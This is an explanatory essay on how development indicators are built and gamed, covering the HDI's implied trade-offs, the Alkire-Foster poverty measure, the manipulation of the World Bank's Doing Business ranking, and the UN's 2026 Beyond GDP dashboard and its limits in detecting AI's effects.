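The geometric mean lowers the price of a year of life most in poor countries, and the price falls almost to zero where income is near the minimum goalpost. In 2008 Zimbabwe's income was barely above the minimum UNDP then used. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, put the price of a year of life there at $0.51, under 0.3% of average income. The next lowest was Liberia's, at $5.51, and in the richest countries it reached about $9,000. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents a year and shortened lives by a year would therefore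 raise the country's HDI. The new mean lowered the price in all but eight of the 169 countries. By contrast, an extra year of schooling became worth many times what it adds to earnings.

The economists William Easterly and Laura Freschi wrote in Aid Watch's *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), "Sorry, Zimbabweans, UNDP thinks your lives are worth 50 cents." The 50 cents is actually the price the index implied for one year of average life expectancy, but they were right that the gap between countries was absurd. The price in the richest country was over 17,000 times the price in the poorest, although incomes differed by a factor of only 460.

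Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the office that produces the index, replied in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that the critics had misread it. He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, not how much anyone values a life. In a rich country, more income adds little to people's capabilities, so it takes a lot of extra income to balance a year of life. Rodríguez also thought the new method had only a small effect on Africa. Sub-Saharan Africa's HDI was 62.3% of the world's under the new method and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

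Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that a trade-off is the ratio of two weights, so every index has one. Rodríguez had praised the geometric mean because it changed how one part of the index substitutes for another, and so could not consistently call it a mistake to calculate the rate of substitution.

Ravallion's argument is stronger. The falling value of extra income explains why the index values a year of life at more dollars in rich countries, but the old formula also allowed for that, and it valued a year at roughly the same share of income everywhere. Rodríguez's argument does not explain why the share should be smaller where people are poorest and die youngest. However, the 51-cent figure depended heavily on one country's collapsed economy and on where the income goalpost was set. UNDP now sets the goalpost at $100, and the effect is milder, as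 the table above shows.

The HDI's trade-offs are hard to fix. Ravallion proposed an alternative, the Chakravarty index, that still gives more credit for gains where a country is weakest. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* compared the two and found that the alternative had more sensible trade-offs but the HDI produced more sensible country rankings. A formula can therefore pass one test of construct validity and fail another. Kula et al. (2025) suggest changing the income goalposts and publishing the results of three ways of combining the indices, with the assumptions behind each. This would take UNDP very little extra work, since it already has the data.

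### Ravallion's case against "mashup" indices

Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, saw the HDI as one case of a wider problem. He used the word "mashup" for a composite index whose makers can choose the ingredients and weights almost freely, limited only by what data exist. Gross domestic product (GDP) is also a composite, but it uses market prices as weights, and economists have debated for decades when those prices are misleading. UNDP has no similar basis for giving health, education and income a third of the weight each.

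Ravallion objected that the makers of these indices rarely define what they are measuring, state the trade-offs, or show how far the ranking would change with other weights. He also doubted that a ranking helps a government decide what to do. In 2010, *Newsweek* ranked the world's best countries by combining dozens of indicators, several of them mashups themselves, and put Finland first. Ravallion, an Australian, was unsure what Australia's fourth place meant. He preferred to track the indicators separately, as the UN has chosen to do in its 2026 dashboard. Anyone who scores an AI model on several effects at once, as in the benchmark ImpactBench, faces the same question of weights.

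UNDP argues that theory does guide the HDI, because the index follows Sen's idea of capabilities. Ravallion found the link loose, since Sen had questioned income as a measure of well-being and had noted that longevity reflects the quantity of life more than its quality. The HDI is still more defensible than most mashup indices, because it has only four indicators and UNDP publishes the whole calculation, so anyone can redo it with a different type of mean.

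His criticism also covered the Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which UNDP began publishing in 2010. Sabina Alkire replied on an Oxfam blog (Green, 2010, *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index*). She agreed that poverty has many dimensions and argued that the MPI adds something because its value is meaningful in itself and analysts can break it down into its parts. The HDI's value isn't meaningful in this way, because nobody can say what 0.515 of human development is. Alkire's stronger argument is that the MPI shows something that separate indicators can't.

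### Counting deprivations in the same person

Two hypothetical towns have ten people each. In both, three people don't get enough food, three never went to school and three have no electricity. In the first town, the same three people lack all three things. In the second, nine different people lack one thing each. A dashboard would show 30% for each problem in both towns, and any average of those figures would also be 30%.

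*Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, by Alkire and the economist James Foster, presents a method that can distinguish the towns. One threshold determines whether a person is deprived of each item, and a second sets how many deprivations make someone poor. Analysts then multiply the headcount ratio by the average share of items that poor people lack to get the adjusted headcount ratio.

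| Who counts as poor | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone lacking two or more items | 30% poor, ratio 0.30 | 0% poor, ratio 0 |
| Anyone lacking one or more items | 30% poor, ratio 0.30 | 90% poor, ratio 0.30 |

The comparison depends heavily on the second threshold. If one deprivation is enough to count as poor, the adjusted ratio is the same in both towns and only the headcount differs. *Understandings and Misunderstandings*, by Alkire and Foster, describes poverty as being deprived in several ways at once, which supports a higher threshold but doesn't determine how high it should be.

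The method needs only a yes-or-no answer for each item, so it works for things that have an order but no natural scale, such as the quality of a floor. The MPI uses ten items. The two for health and two for education each count for a sixth of the total, and the six for living standards, such as electricity and clean water, each count for an eighteenth. A household counts as poor if the weights of its deprivations add up to at least a third.

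The weights in the Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) contain trade-offs as awkward as the HDI's. A child's death counts the same as having no electricity, no proper toilet and a dirt floor. In UNDP's example of four invented households, a family that has lost a child and cooks with wood or dung scores 22%, below the one-third cutoff, so it is not counted as poor. The other three households are poor and hold 16 of the 20 people, so the headcount ratio is 80%. Those 16 people are deprived in 56.3% of the weighted indicators on average, and multiplying the two percentages gives an MPI of 0.450.

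Unlike a headcount, the MPI falls when a family becomes less poor without escaping poverty. However, an official could still game it by first helping households near the poverty threshold, which is a score of one third. One of the poor households has five people and a score of 38.9%. Giving it electricity and clean water would take it below the threshold, so its entire score would drop out of the total and the MPI would fall from 0.450 to 0.353. Giving the same two things to the worst-off household, which has seven people and a score of 72.2%, would only cut the MPI to 0.411. The poverty gap index doesn't have this flaw, because it has no jump at the threshold.

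Only a survey that covers every item for the same people can show who falls short on several at once. UNDP's inequality-adjusted HDI lowers each index according to how unevenly people share it, which cuts Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437. It can't identify people who fall short on several items, because UNDP takes life expectancy, schooling and incomes from separate sources and many countries have no single survey that covers all three. Anyone tracking AI's effects will have the same difficulty. If, because of AI, some people lose their jobs, some become lonelier and some children learn less, employment statistics, an app's logs and school tests can't show whether these are the same families.

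### The 2026 report and AI

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, published on 1 December 2026, uses the HDI mainly to measure a slowdown. The world's score rose by about 0.005 per year before 2020 but by 0.001 in 2025. Progress has never been slower outside the pandemic years. At this pace the world will reach 0.800, the start of the "very high" category, in about 2060 instead of about 2030.

The thirty-year delay is less precise than it sounds. The dates imply that the world is roughly 0.035 short of the threshold, a gap that would take seven years to close at the old pace and 35 at the new one. If the annual gain recovered to just 0.002, the world would reach the threshold in about 2043. The same release, UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, also reports that every developing region is below its pre-2020 trend. That finding is sounder because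 it doesn't depend on extending one poor year for decades.

The 2026 report also introduces a Nature Relationship Index, which hides as much as the HDI does. Countries with low and very high HDIs score almost the same on it, 0.62 and 0.61. People in poorer countries tend to live closer to nature and their economies damage it less, while richer countries protect more habitat and have more public open space in cities.

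AI was the theme of the previous year's report, *A matter of choice* (2025), for which UNDP ran a global survey. The survey's best-known result is that about two thirds of people will probably soon use AI for education, health or work. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (2025) described these people as hoping to use AI within a year, whereas CADE's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), a summary by a digital policy project, described them as expecting to. Someone whose employer is about to install an AI system may expect to use it without hoping to. Either way, the result is about future use, not whether AI has improved anyone's life.

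UNDP has also worked on using AI to improve the HDI. Its staff co-wrote a study in *Nature Communications* that estimated the index for small areas from satellite images and showed that development varies sharply within countries (UNDP, *HDRO co-authors cutting-edge research using AI and satellite imagery to estimate HDI*, 2026).

AI can affect the HDI only through length of life, years of schooling or income. An AI tutor that taught children twice as much in the same number of school years would leave the education index unchanged. A chatbot that made millions of people lonelier would not lower the HDI either, unless they also died younger, left school earlier or earned less.

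## The World Bank's Doing Business ranking: how an indicator gets gamed

Mahbub ul Haq wanted the HDI to rank countries because rankings get attention. The World Bank's Doing Business report, which ranked countries by how easy it was to run a business there, got so much attention that presidents announced the rank they wanted their countries to reach. The Bank closed it in 2021, after staff reported that they had altered figures under pressure from managers. Governments and the Bank had also distorted the ranking in ways that broke no rules.

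### What the ranking measured

Doing Business scored each country's written rules for a standard firm. For starting a business, it measured the procedures, days, fees and minimum capital that the law required. The ranking began with five indicators for 133 countries, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. The final version had 41 indicators on ten topics for 190 countries, according to the World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020).

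The World Bank based the ranking on questionnaires. Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development notes that these went to a very small sample of experts, mostly lawyers, management consultants and government officials. The experts described what would happen to an imaginary firm if officials applied the law strictly. The firm was in the country's main business city, except in eleven large countries, where the Bank averaged results for two cities. The Bank scored the answers from 0 (worst practice) to 100 (best practice), averaged the scores and ranked the countries.

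Cutting a procedure or fee raised a country's score, regardless of the rule's purpose. Sandefur and Wadhwa objected in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings* that the index counted the burdens of regulation and none of its benefits, so a country with no government would have done very well. By 2018 that was an exaggeration, because the Bank had added scores for the quality of building control, land registries and courts, but taxes and most procedures still only counted against a country.

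### Why governments cared

From the 2006 edition onwards, the Bank ranked every country to put pressure on governments. A 2005 staff report explained that, as in sports, "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that the index got more media mentions than seven rival indexes combined. Vladimir Putin ordered that Russia climb from 120th place to 20th by 2018. By 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used the indicators to plan reforms.

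Governments often said that a better rank would attract investors, and Doshi and colleagues tested whether investors pay attention to rank. They gave 150 American investment professionals a description of an unnamed country, using India's figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income. One group learned that the country ranked 30th, another that it ranked 130th, and a third got no rank. The participants then rated how likely they were to recommend investing there on a seven-point scale.

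The group told that the rank was 30th scored about 1.1 points higher than the group told it was 130th. The group given no rank also scored about a point higher than the group told 130th, and did not differ detectably from the group told 30th. This suggests that the effect came from a bad rank putting investors off, rather than a good one attracting them. The experiment shows that politicians had some reason to fear a bad rank, but not that ranks affect actual investment, because real investors have far more information than the participants were given.

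### Reforming what the ranking scored

Between 2007 and 2014, countries with reform committees made 2.7 scored reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in countries without them. They climbed about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 elsewhere. Doshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the committees picked reforms for their effect on the ranking. It could also mean that governments with committees were more competent, although the two groups had similar incomes, growth and initial ranks.

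India explicitly targeted the ranking. Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, promised to lift the country into the top 50 and later the top 30. About a month after he announced the effort, a government department published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost exactly. India cut the time to register a business from 27 days to 1, and ranked its own states on how well they carried out a 98-point plan. The country rose from 130th to 100th in the 2018 edition, and to 77th a year later.

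In *The Un-Ease Of Doing Business After India's Anti-Reforms*, Rossow accepted that the reforms were real in Delhi and Mumbai, the two cities the Bank looked at. But he argued that for every positive reform, the government had recently taken at least half a step backwards elsewhere, mostly on matters the ranking didn't cover.

Some of India's 30-place rise came from changes in the Bank's method rather than from reform. Sandefur and Wadhwa's *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India’s Rise* (Center for Global Development, 2018) recalculated the ranking to remove their effect. In 2014, for example, India scored 81.25 for access to credit under the old method and 65 under the new one, so the paper multiplied India's later credit scores by the ratio of the two, 1.25. On this basis India rose by only 5 places. The calculation assumes that this ratio would have stayed the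 same, which nobody can check because the Bank stopped collecting some of the data used in the old method.

The Bank's own figures also imply a smaller rise. It had revised India's score for the 2017 edition from 55.27 to 56.05, which would have put India at 123rd instead of 130th. On comparable data, then, India rose 23 places. A revision of less than a point made a difference of seven places because so many countries had similar scores.

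Shanta Devarajan, a senior economist at the World Bank, replied in *Wrong criticisms of Doing Business* that India was one of only three countries to make eight reforms in a single year. Sandefur accepted that India had reformed. They disagreed about whether the size of the jump meant anything, and Sandefur was right, since the Bank's press release had put the jump in its headline while its staff were discouraging comparisons between years.

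Better scores were also a poor guide to what firms experienced. Doshi and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett that compared the written rules with the Bank's surveys of firms and found the two largely unrelated. Firms in some countries ranked low for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in countries ranked higher. According to Sandefur and Wadhwa, improvements in a country's score didn't reliably predict changes in firms' survey answers either.

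This may not be a case of Goodhart's law, because the written rules may never have been a good indicator of how officials treat firms. Either way, a government could rise in the ranking by changing the law while firms waited as long as before, much as an AI company can train a model to get high ratings from users without making it more useful to them.

### Changes of method: Chile

In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he owed Chile an apology. Chile had fallen in the ranking under its socialist president, Michelle Bachelet, largely because the Bank kept changing its method, and he suggested that staff might have had political motives. A few days later he wrote that he had seen no sign of manipulation, and he left the Bank that month. Romer recalculated the ranking in a blog post, *Doing Business*, using only the variables available in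 all five editions from 2014 to 2018. In this version, Chile fell 5 places instead of the published 21 to 23.

Augusto Lopez-Claros, who had run the ranking, called the charge of targeting Chile "wholly without merit" in a reply in Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018). He said the changes followed the advice of an expert panel in 2013, and that Chile had made only 2 reforms over four editions while Mexico made 8 and Colombia 6. At the time, the Bank was also negotiating with Bachelet's government to open a research centre in Santiago.

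The Bank then had two finance researchers audit the figures. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the "Ease of Doing Business" Indicators*, traced Chile's questionnaires through to its published scores in the 2015 to 2017 editions and found no discrepancy. They also examined eleven changes of method, eight of which lowered Chile's score on the relevant topic, but most of those eight lowered the average country's score too. Relative to that average, the changes lowered Chile's overall score by 0.1 points in the 2015 edition, raised it by 0.1 in 2016 and lowered it by 0.4 in 2017.

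These small numbers are compatible with Romer's large ones because Chile's rank depended on the countries with scores close to its own, and the average across all countries is a poor guide to how the changes affected those. Most likely, nobody falsified Chile's data, and the changes in method caused most of its fall.

The audit couldn't rule out a subtler bias. When researchers can see the results before they settle the method, they are more likely to question results that surprise them. Sandefur and Wadhwa pointed out that if innocent changes had put Chile first in the world, the team would surely have checked its method again. Morck and Shou recommended changing the method less often and publishing a second set of indicators that never changes.

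The auditors also concluded that the Bank's reviews made it "exceedingly improbable" that anyone could manipulate a single country's figures. Eight months earlier, Bank staff had manipulated China's figures in an edition the audit did not cover.

### Altered data

The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who had caused the changes and why. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

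In 2017 the Bank was negotiating with its member governments for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained repeatedly that 78th place didn't reflect their reforms. The finished 2018 edition put China at 85th, because similar countries had improved more. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked where China would rank if its data included Hong Kong's, and it would have ranked 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. The team also considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule would have raised other countries' rankings.

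Some of the team's leaders then looked for debatable figures they could change without affecting other countries. One was the score for a Chinese law on secured loans, about which experts disagreed. They changed three figures, which raised China's score by nearly a point and put it back at 78th.

According to Machen and colleagues, Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report and by then a director at the Bank, wanted to remove Jordan from the top of the 2020 edition's list of most improved countries. An employee checked Jordan's data and found them correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. This also changed the score of the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax system. Djankov told the team not to count some of Azerbaijan's reforms, although it had confirmed most of them. BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reported the Bank's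 December 2020 corrections.

| Country and edition | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 78th | 85th |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Most improved country | Not the most improved |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | 16th | 16th, with a slightly lower score |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | Not among the top ten improvers | Among the top ten improvers |

Those named disputed much of this. Leaders of the team told Machen and colleagues that Georgieva had asked Djankov to get involved in the 2018 edition. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), denied this, but the investigators found the team's account more credible. The IMF's board reviewed the matter in October 2021 and kept her in the job. Kim said his staff might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for an instruction to improve it, and the investigators found no proof that he had ordered any improper change.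 Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 edition, but the investigators did not believe him because emails and building access records contradicted him. He defended the decision on Azerbaijan, saying he suspected its government of influencing the people who answered the questionnaires. The investigators did not accuse any government of acting improperly.

The Bank's internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine reported pressure to manipulate data, and eight of those said they had done it. They had not complained earlier because they feared retaliation. The Bank also sold governments, including Saudi Arabia's, advice on the reforms that the ranking scored, so it had a financial interest in its clients rising in the ranking. Machen and colleagues warned that this could look like a pay-to-play scheme.

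### The closure and B-READY

In December 2020 the World Bank still planned to publish a 2021 edition with corrected data (World Bank, 2020). It discontinued the report on 16 September 2021, the day it released the law firm's findings. The 2013 panel, led by the former South African finance minister Trevor Manuel, had advised the Bank to drop the overall ranking, but the Bank had refused.

The replacement, Business Ready or B-READY, first appeared in October 2024. The World Bank's *B-READY 2024 report* (2024) scores countries separately on their regulations, their public services and how efficiently the two work in practice, and sorts them into groups instead of giving an overall ranking. The Bank combines experts' answers with surveys of firms, and it has published a manual of the procedures and safeguards that its staff must follow. The latest edition, *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* (2025),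 came out on 29 December 2025 and covers 101 economies, with a fuller edition planned for 2026.

Surveying firms is the most useful change, because a government can't alter what thousands of firms experience just by rewriting a law. According to AzRanking's *World Bank's Business Ready 2025 Report highly rates Azerbaijan's financial services*, Azerbaijan scores 94.1 for its rules on financial services but 77.5 for how they work in practice, a gap that the old ranking would have hidden. The article also suggests that countries will go on advertising their best scores. *World Bank launches new business climate survey* (Lawder, Reuters) likewise named the top scorer in each of the first edition's three categories.

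### Did the ranking do some good anyway?

Defenders of Doing Business argue that even a gamed ranking got governments to cut red tape. A column in ThePrint conceded that the ranking could differ starkly from reality in India, but called it a step in the right direction that the government was talking about the subject at all. Morck and Shou thought the Bank could use national pride to encourage reform.

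There is modest evidence that the ranking changed laws. In 2002 only 13% of countries required fewer than six procedures to start a business, and by 2014 half did. Much of that might have happened anyway, so Doshi and colleagues tested whether progress sped up once the Bank began ranking every country in 2006. Allowing for the existing trend, they found about 2% fewer procedures and 5% lower costs, and no clear change in waiting times or minimum capital. Both effects narrowly miss statistical significance at the 5% level. The test may understate the effect, since the Bank had already published scores and lists of the best and worst countries.

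The evidence that firms benefited is even weaker, because the scores had little to do with what firms reported. Doshi and colleagues also think that Modi would have been a reformer anyway, and that the index mainly influenced which reforms he chose. If so, the ranking may have drawn effort away from problems that mattered more to Indian firms.

Altering the data was still wrong. Azerbaijan lost credit for reforms that the Bank's team had checked, and Jordan lost first place because the team raised another country's score to put it ahead. Governments that expect their scores to be altered have less reason to reform.

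Bloomberg Businessweek's *The World Bank's Regulation Rankings* proposed keeping the survey and dropping the rankings, which is roughly what the Bank has now done. Governments can still find out which of their procedures are slow, and Bank staff no longer have an overall rank to protect. But the overall rank also made presidents pay attention, and with only two editions of B-READY published, it is too early to tell whether governments will reform as much without it.

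## The UN's 2026 dashboard: who chooses the measures of progress

In 2024, United Nations member states asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for a small set of indicators to complement gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces. He appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, whose 14 members were mostly economists or statisticians. In May 2026 the group proposed 31 indicators in its report, *Counting What Counts*, and the UN is now considering them. The group could not agree on a single figure to summarize the indicators.

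### What GDP leaves out

Economists have warned for over ninety years against treating national income as a measure of welfare. The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026) notes that Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from them.

GDP counts paid activity, whether or not it leaves anyone better off. In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), the former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, point out that GDP rises when workers fell a forest or clean up an oil spill, but not when a parent cares for a child. If two parents each pay the other $2,000 a month to look after their children, GDP goes up by $4,000 a month, although the children get no more care. GDP also doesn't reflect who receives the income, and subtracts nothing when a country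 uses up its soil or fish.

These omissions can change a verdict. GDP per person grew by 25% in the United States between 2010 and 2023 and by 17% in the European Union. Brosio and Giovannini (2026) report in *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe* that, over the same years, a well-being index from the European Commission's research service rose by 9.5 points in the EU and 1.2 in the US. They are not neutral, since one of the two co-wrote the study behind the index and Giovannini sat on the UN group. The index also depends on how its components are weighted. But they report that life expectancy, traffic safety and income inequality all favour Europe, and no choice of weights among those three could put the US ahead.

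The UN group makes the same argument about AI, which could bring much faster productivity growth, mass unemployment and new weapons, possibly all at once. The group writes that judging AI's merit by its contribution to GDP alone would be "myopic". If a company replaces 100 clerks with an AI system and sells as much as before, 100 households lose a wage. GDP barely changes, because the money that paid the clerks now goes to the company's owners and its AI supplier.

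### How the group picked 31 indicators

The group sorted its indicators into four components.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, multidimensional poverty |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Environmental assets, trust in other people |

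It preferred indicators that matter for policy, are easy to understand and follow agreed international methods. It also wanted data that statisticians produce regularly and that cover much of the world's population. It left out what it calls enablers, such as research and well-governed technology, because it wanted the dashboard to measure outcomes.

Fifteen of the 31 indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the targets that UN members set in 2015 for 2030. The group's mandate required it to build on the SDGs, and governments did not want a second reporting system. Countries already have methods for these indicators, and international agencies are already responsible for them. Participants at a UN trade conference in October 2025 wanted 15 to 20 indicators, according to the United Nations (2026) log of the process, but by March 2026 the experts were planning about 30,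 as Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari reported.

Favouring available data weakens construct validity. The group measures regional inequality by the share of rural people who live within 2 km of a road passable all year. This works in a country with few good roads, but it would show almost no inequality in Italy or Britain, where regions differ greatly in income and health. The group measures peace by deaths in conflict, so a dictatorship that crushes all opposition could look peaceful. It concedes that its indicators for peace and human rights give only a partial view, and that nobody can meaningfully reduce torture or forced disappearances to a metric. It also lists mental health, social cohesion beyond loneliness, and the spread of digital opportunity and risk as areas that need better measures.

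The group preferred indicators with available data, but those data are not always recent or complete. It put 20 of its indicators in the top tier for data quality, including violence by partners, which has figures only for 2018, and the intactness of biodiversity, which has none after 2014. Only 18% of countries have data on satisfaction with public services, and only 26% on whether people feel safe walking alone after dark. The life satisfaction and loneliness figures come from Gallup, a private polling company, and the group wants countries to run their own surveys instead. The United Nations (2026) press release calls the dashboard "ready-to-use", but in most countries that is true of perhaps half of it. Mexico, one of the more enthusiastic governments, has mapped 21 of the 31 indicators.

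### A dashboard now, headline figures later

The group chose a dashboard because it shows where a country is doing well and where it is failing. However, if health improves while inequality worsens, a dashboard can't show whether the country is better off overall. The group thinks much of GDP's influence comes from its being a single number that anyone can compare across countries and years. The group therefore recommends developing a few headline figures to publish alongside GDP, and describes two possibilities.

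One indicator adjusts household income for inequality. The group does not fix a formula, but a simple version multiplies average income by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has it all). Sen proposed this in the 1970s. Dividing the result by 1 minus a reference country's Gini coefficient, here 0.36, adjusts income upward for countries more equal than the reference and downward for less equal ones.

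| Invented country | Income per person | Gini coefficient | Adjusted income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $36,000 | 0.45 | $30,900 |
| B | $30,000 | 0.25 | $35,200 |

Country A is 20% richer, but B scores 14% higher. The reference level doesn't affect this ranking because it scales both countries' scores equally. The group would set it at the world median in a base year and hold it constant, because if it changed with the world median, a rise in inequality everywhere could leave the scores almost unchanged.

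The other possibility starts from the same adjusted income and lowers it when a country falls short of a benchmark, such as the median, in health, environmental quality or other areas. This would make the trade-offs explicit, whereas the HDI puts a hidden monetary value on a year of life. But a country already above the benchmark would get no credit for further gains, so the benchmark would have the drawbacks of a poverty line.

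In its box on aggregate indices, the group explains how the weights can be set. Statistical techniques can derive them from the data, for example by giving more weight to indicators that move together. These weights look objective, but they don't measure how much each indicator matters to people. Equal weights, as in the HDI, are easy to explain, though the group calls them "essentially arbitrary". Experts or the public can also choose the weights through consultations, but the results depend on how the organisers frame the questions and who takes part.

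The last method takes the weights from people's own preferences. Researchers might compare how satisfied people are with their lives at different levels of income and health. If poor health goes with as large a fall in satisfaction as losing half one's income, the index treats the two as equally bad. This method has the best justification of the four, but it is hard to apply because dissatisfaction may itself lower people's income. Researchers have estimated weights for life expectancy but not yet for several other areas.

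Both of the group's options start from income. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025) would directly assess what people are able to do and be, instead of using money-based measures.

The experts failed to agree on a headline figure, and published reactions are also split. Bizikova and Adhikari, who reviewed them, found that some writers think only a composite index can compete with GDP, while others fear that a single figure would defeat the purpose. Some also think that 31 indicators are too many to guide a government. Britain has found a useful compromise. It publishes 59 measures annually and seven headline measures quarterly, without merging the seven into one, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026). Quarterly publication matters because GDP comes out every quarter, while several of the UN indicators arrive two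 to four years late.

### Could the dashboard detect an effect of AI?

None of the 31 indicators mentions AI, but AI could plausibly move at least a third of them.

| Indicator | How AI could move it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Labour underutilisation (unemployment plus people who want more work) | Employers need fewer staff, or new jobs appear | A third of countries lack annual data |
| Pupils' reading and maths | Better tutoring, or pupils handing their work to AI | Latest data from 2023 |
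| Loneliness | Chatbots provide company, or replace friends | Small national samples |
| Wealth share of the richest 1% | Owners of AI companies gain most | Most figures come from models |
| Satisfaction with public services | Faster answers, or nobody to talk to | Data for 18% of countries |

Some of the data were also too old to show much about AI's effects. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but when the group checked its sources in early 2026, the latest figures for healthy life expectancy were from 2021 and those for trust in other people were from 2022.

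Even with up-to-date figures, a national average can hide a large effect on a minority. Suppose a tenth of a country's people talk to an AI companion every day, and this raises their chance of feeling lonely from 20% to 25%. The national rate would rise by half a percentage point. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people per country, which gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so its survey could not reliably detect the change.

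The same survey could be more useful if it asked people about their use of AI. Gallup covers more than 140 countries, and pooling their responses would give about 14,000 daily AI users in this example, enough to detect a five-point difference from non-users. That difference would be only a correlation, but researchers could use it to decide where to run an experiment. The dashboard doesn't measure AI use, so even a large change in one of its indicators would not be evidence that AI was responsible.

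The closest indicator is the share of young people and adults with digital skills. The UN's telecommunications agency bases it on whether people have recently done tasks such as using a formula in a spreadsheet. Someone who now asks an AI system to build the spreadsheet might count as having lost a skill or gained one, depending on how they read the question. The group wants statisticians to review this indicator regularly. It also expects AI to affect almost every area of its framework, and recommends a permanent expert body to revise the dashboard as technology changes.

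### Experts, governments or the public

The UN has tried letting a few officials choose its development goals, and then letting governments negotiate them. In 2000 its members signed the Millennium Declaration, a long list of promises. The next year a small group of officials from the UN, the World Bank and other international bodies turned part of it into the eight Millennium Development Goals. Mark Malloch-Brown, who then ran UNDP, later told the *Guardian* that the list had already gone to the printers when he passed the head of the UN's environment programme in a corridor and realised that they had forgotten the environment, which they added just in time.

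The officials also measured progress from 1990 instead of 2000, so the fall in poverty that China had already achieved in the 1990s counted towards the target. Almost nobody outside the group had a chance to object to this baseline. But the goals were short enough to remember, and aid agencies organised their work around them for 15 years.

Governments drafted the successors to these goals in the open. From 2013, seventy countries shared 30 seats on a working group, while millions of people ranked their priorities in a UN survey. The process produced 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) and 169 targets, for which statisticians later chose more than 230 indicators. The drafters remembered the environment, but very few people could list the goals. Kaushik Basu, co-chair of the new expert group, called its dashboard a middle ground between the SDGs and GDP, according to the UN transcript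 of the launch.

Britain began by asking the public what matters to them, in a national debate that its statistics office opened in November 2010. It drew about 34,000 responses over five months, and health, relationships, work and the environment came up repeatedly. Statisticians turned the answers into a set of measures, which they have since revised. During the pandemic, for instance, they gave more attention to the gender pay gap and unpaid care. Iceland also based its 39 indicators on what people said they valued.

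The case for experts is mainly technical. They know which survey questions give stable answers and which statistics are comparable across countries. They can also insist on measures that governments would rather not publish and that few people would think to request, such as the share of time that women and men spend on unpaid care. But nobody elected them, and they share blind spots, as the officials of 2001 showed.

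Governments have a claim to choose the measures because they will have to collect the data and act on them. At the launch, the G77, a bloc of developing countries, insisted that member states should drive the process from now on. But the indicators will also measure governments' own performance, and Doing Business showed how hard some governments will push for a better rank. The expert group urges researchers and civil society to publish their own analyses of human rights and inequality, where governments may have conflicts of interest.

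The public knows best what a good life involves, and indicators that people helped to choose are harder for the next government to drop. But people who answer a consultation are rarely typical of the country, and they cannot be expected to know whether a measure is sound. Consultation can also make the choice of indicators more cautious. Many of those the UN group consulted warned it against politically sensitive or contested ones.

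In the British approach, the public said what mattered and statisticians decided how to measure it. This is a sensible division of work, but it does not settle what to do when people disagree or have come to accept something they shouldn't have to.

### Sen and Nussbaum on lists

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks such cases call for a fixed list. Like Sen, she judges a society by people's capabilities. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), she argued that praising freedom in general gives no guidance, because some freedoms, such as an employer's freedom to harass staff, are bad. Her list has ten central capabilities, including bodily health, emotions, play and control over one's environment. She also worried that people adapt to deprivation. A woman who was never allowed to attend school may say she is content, and a survey would record her as doing well.

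Sen refused to write such a list. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he objected to theorists fixing one list for every purpose without public discussion, though he accepted lists in general and had helped choose the three parts of the HDI. He argued that the right list depends on its purpose and changes with circumstances. In India at independence in 1947, he wrote, basic schooling and health would have come first, and few would have worried about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet later made that an important capability too.

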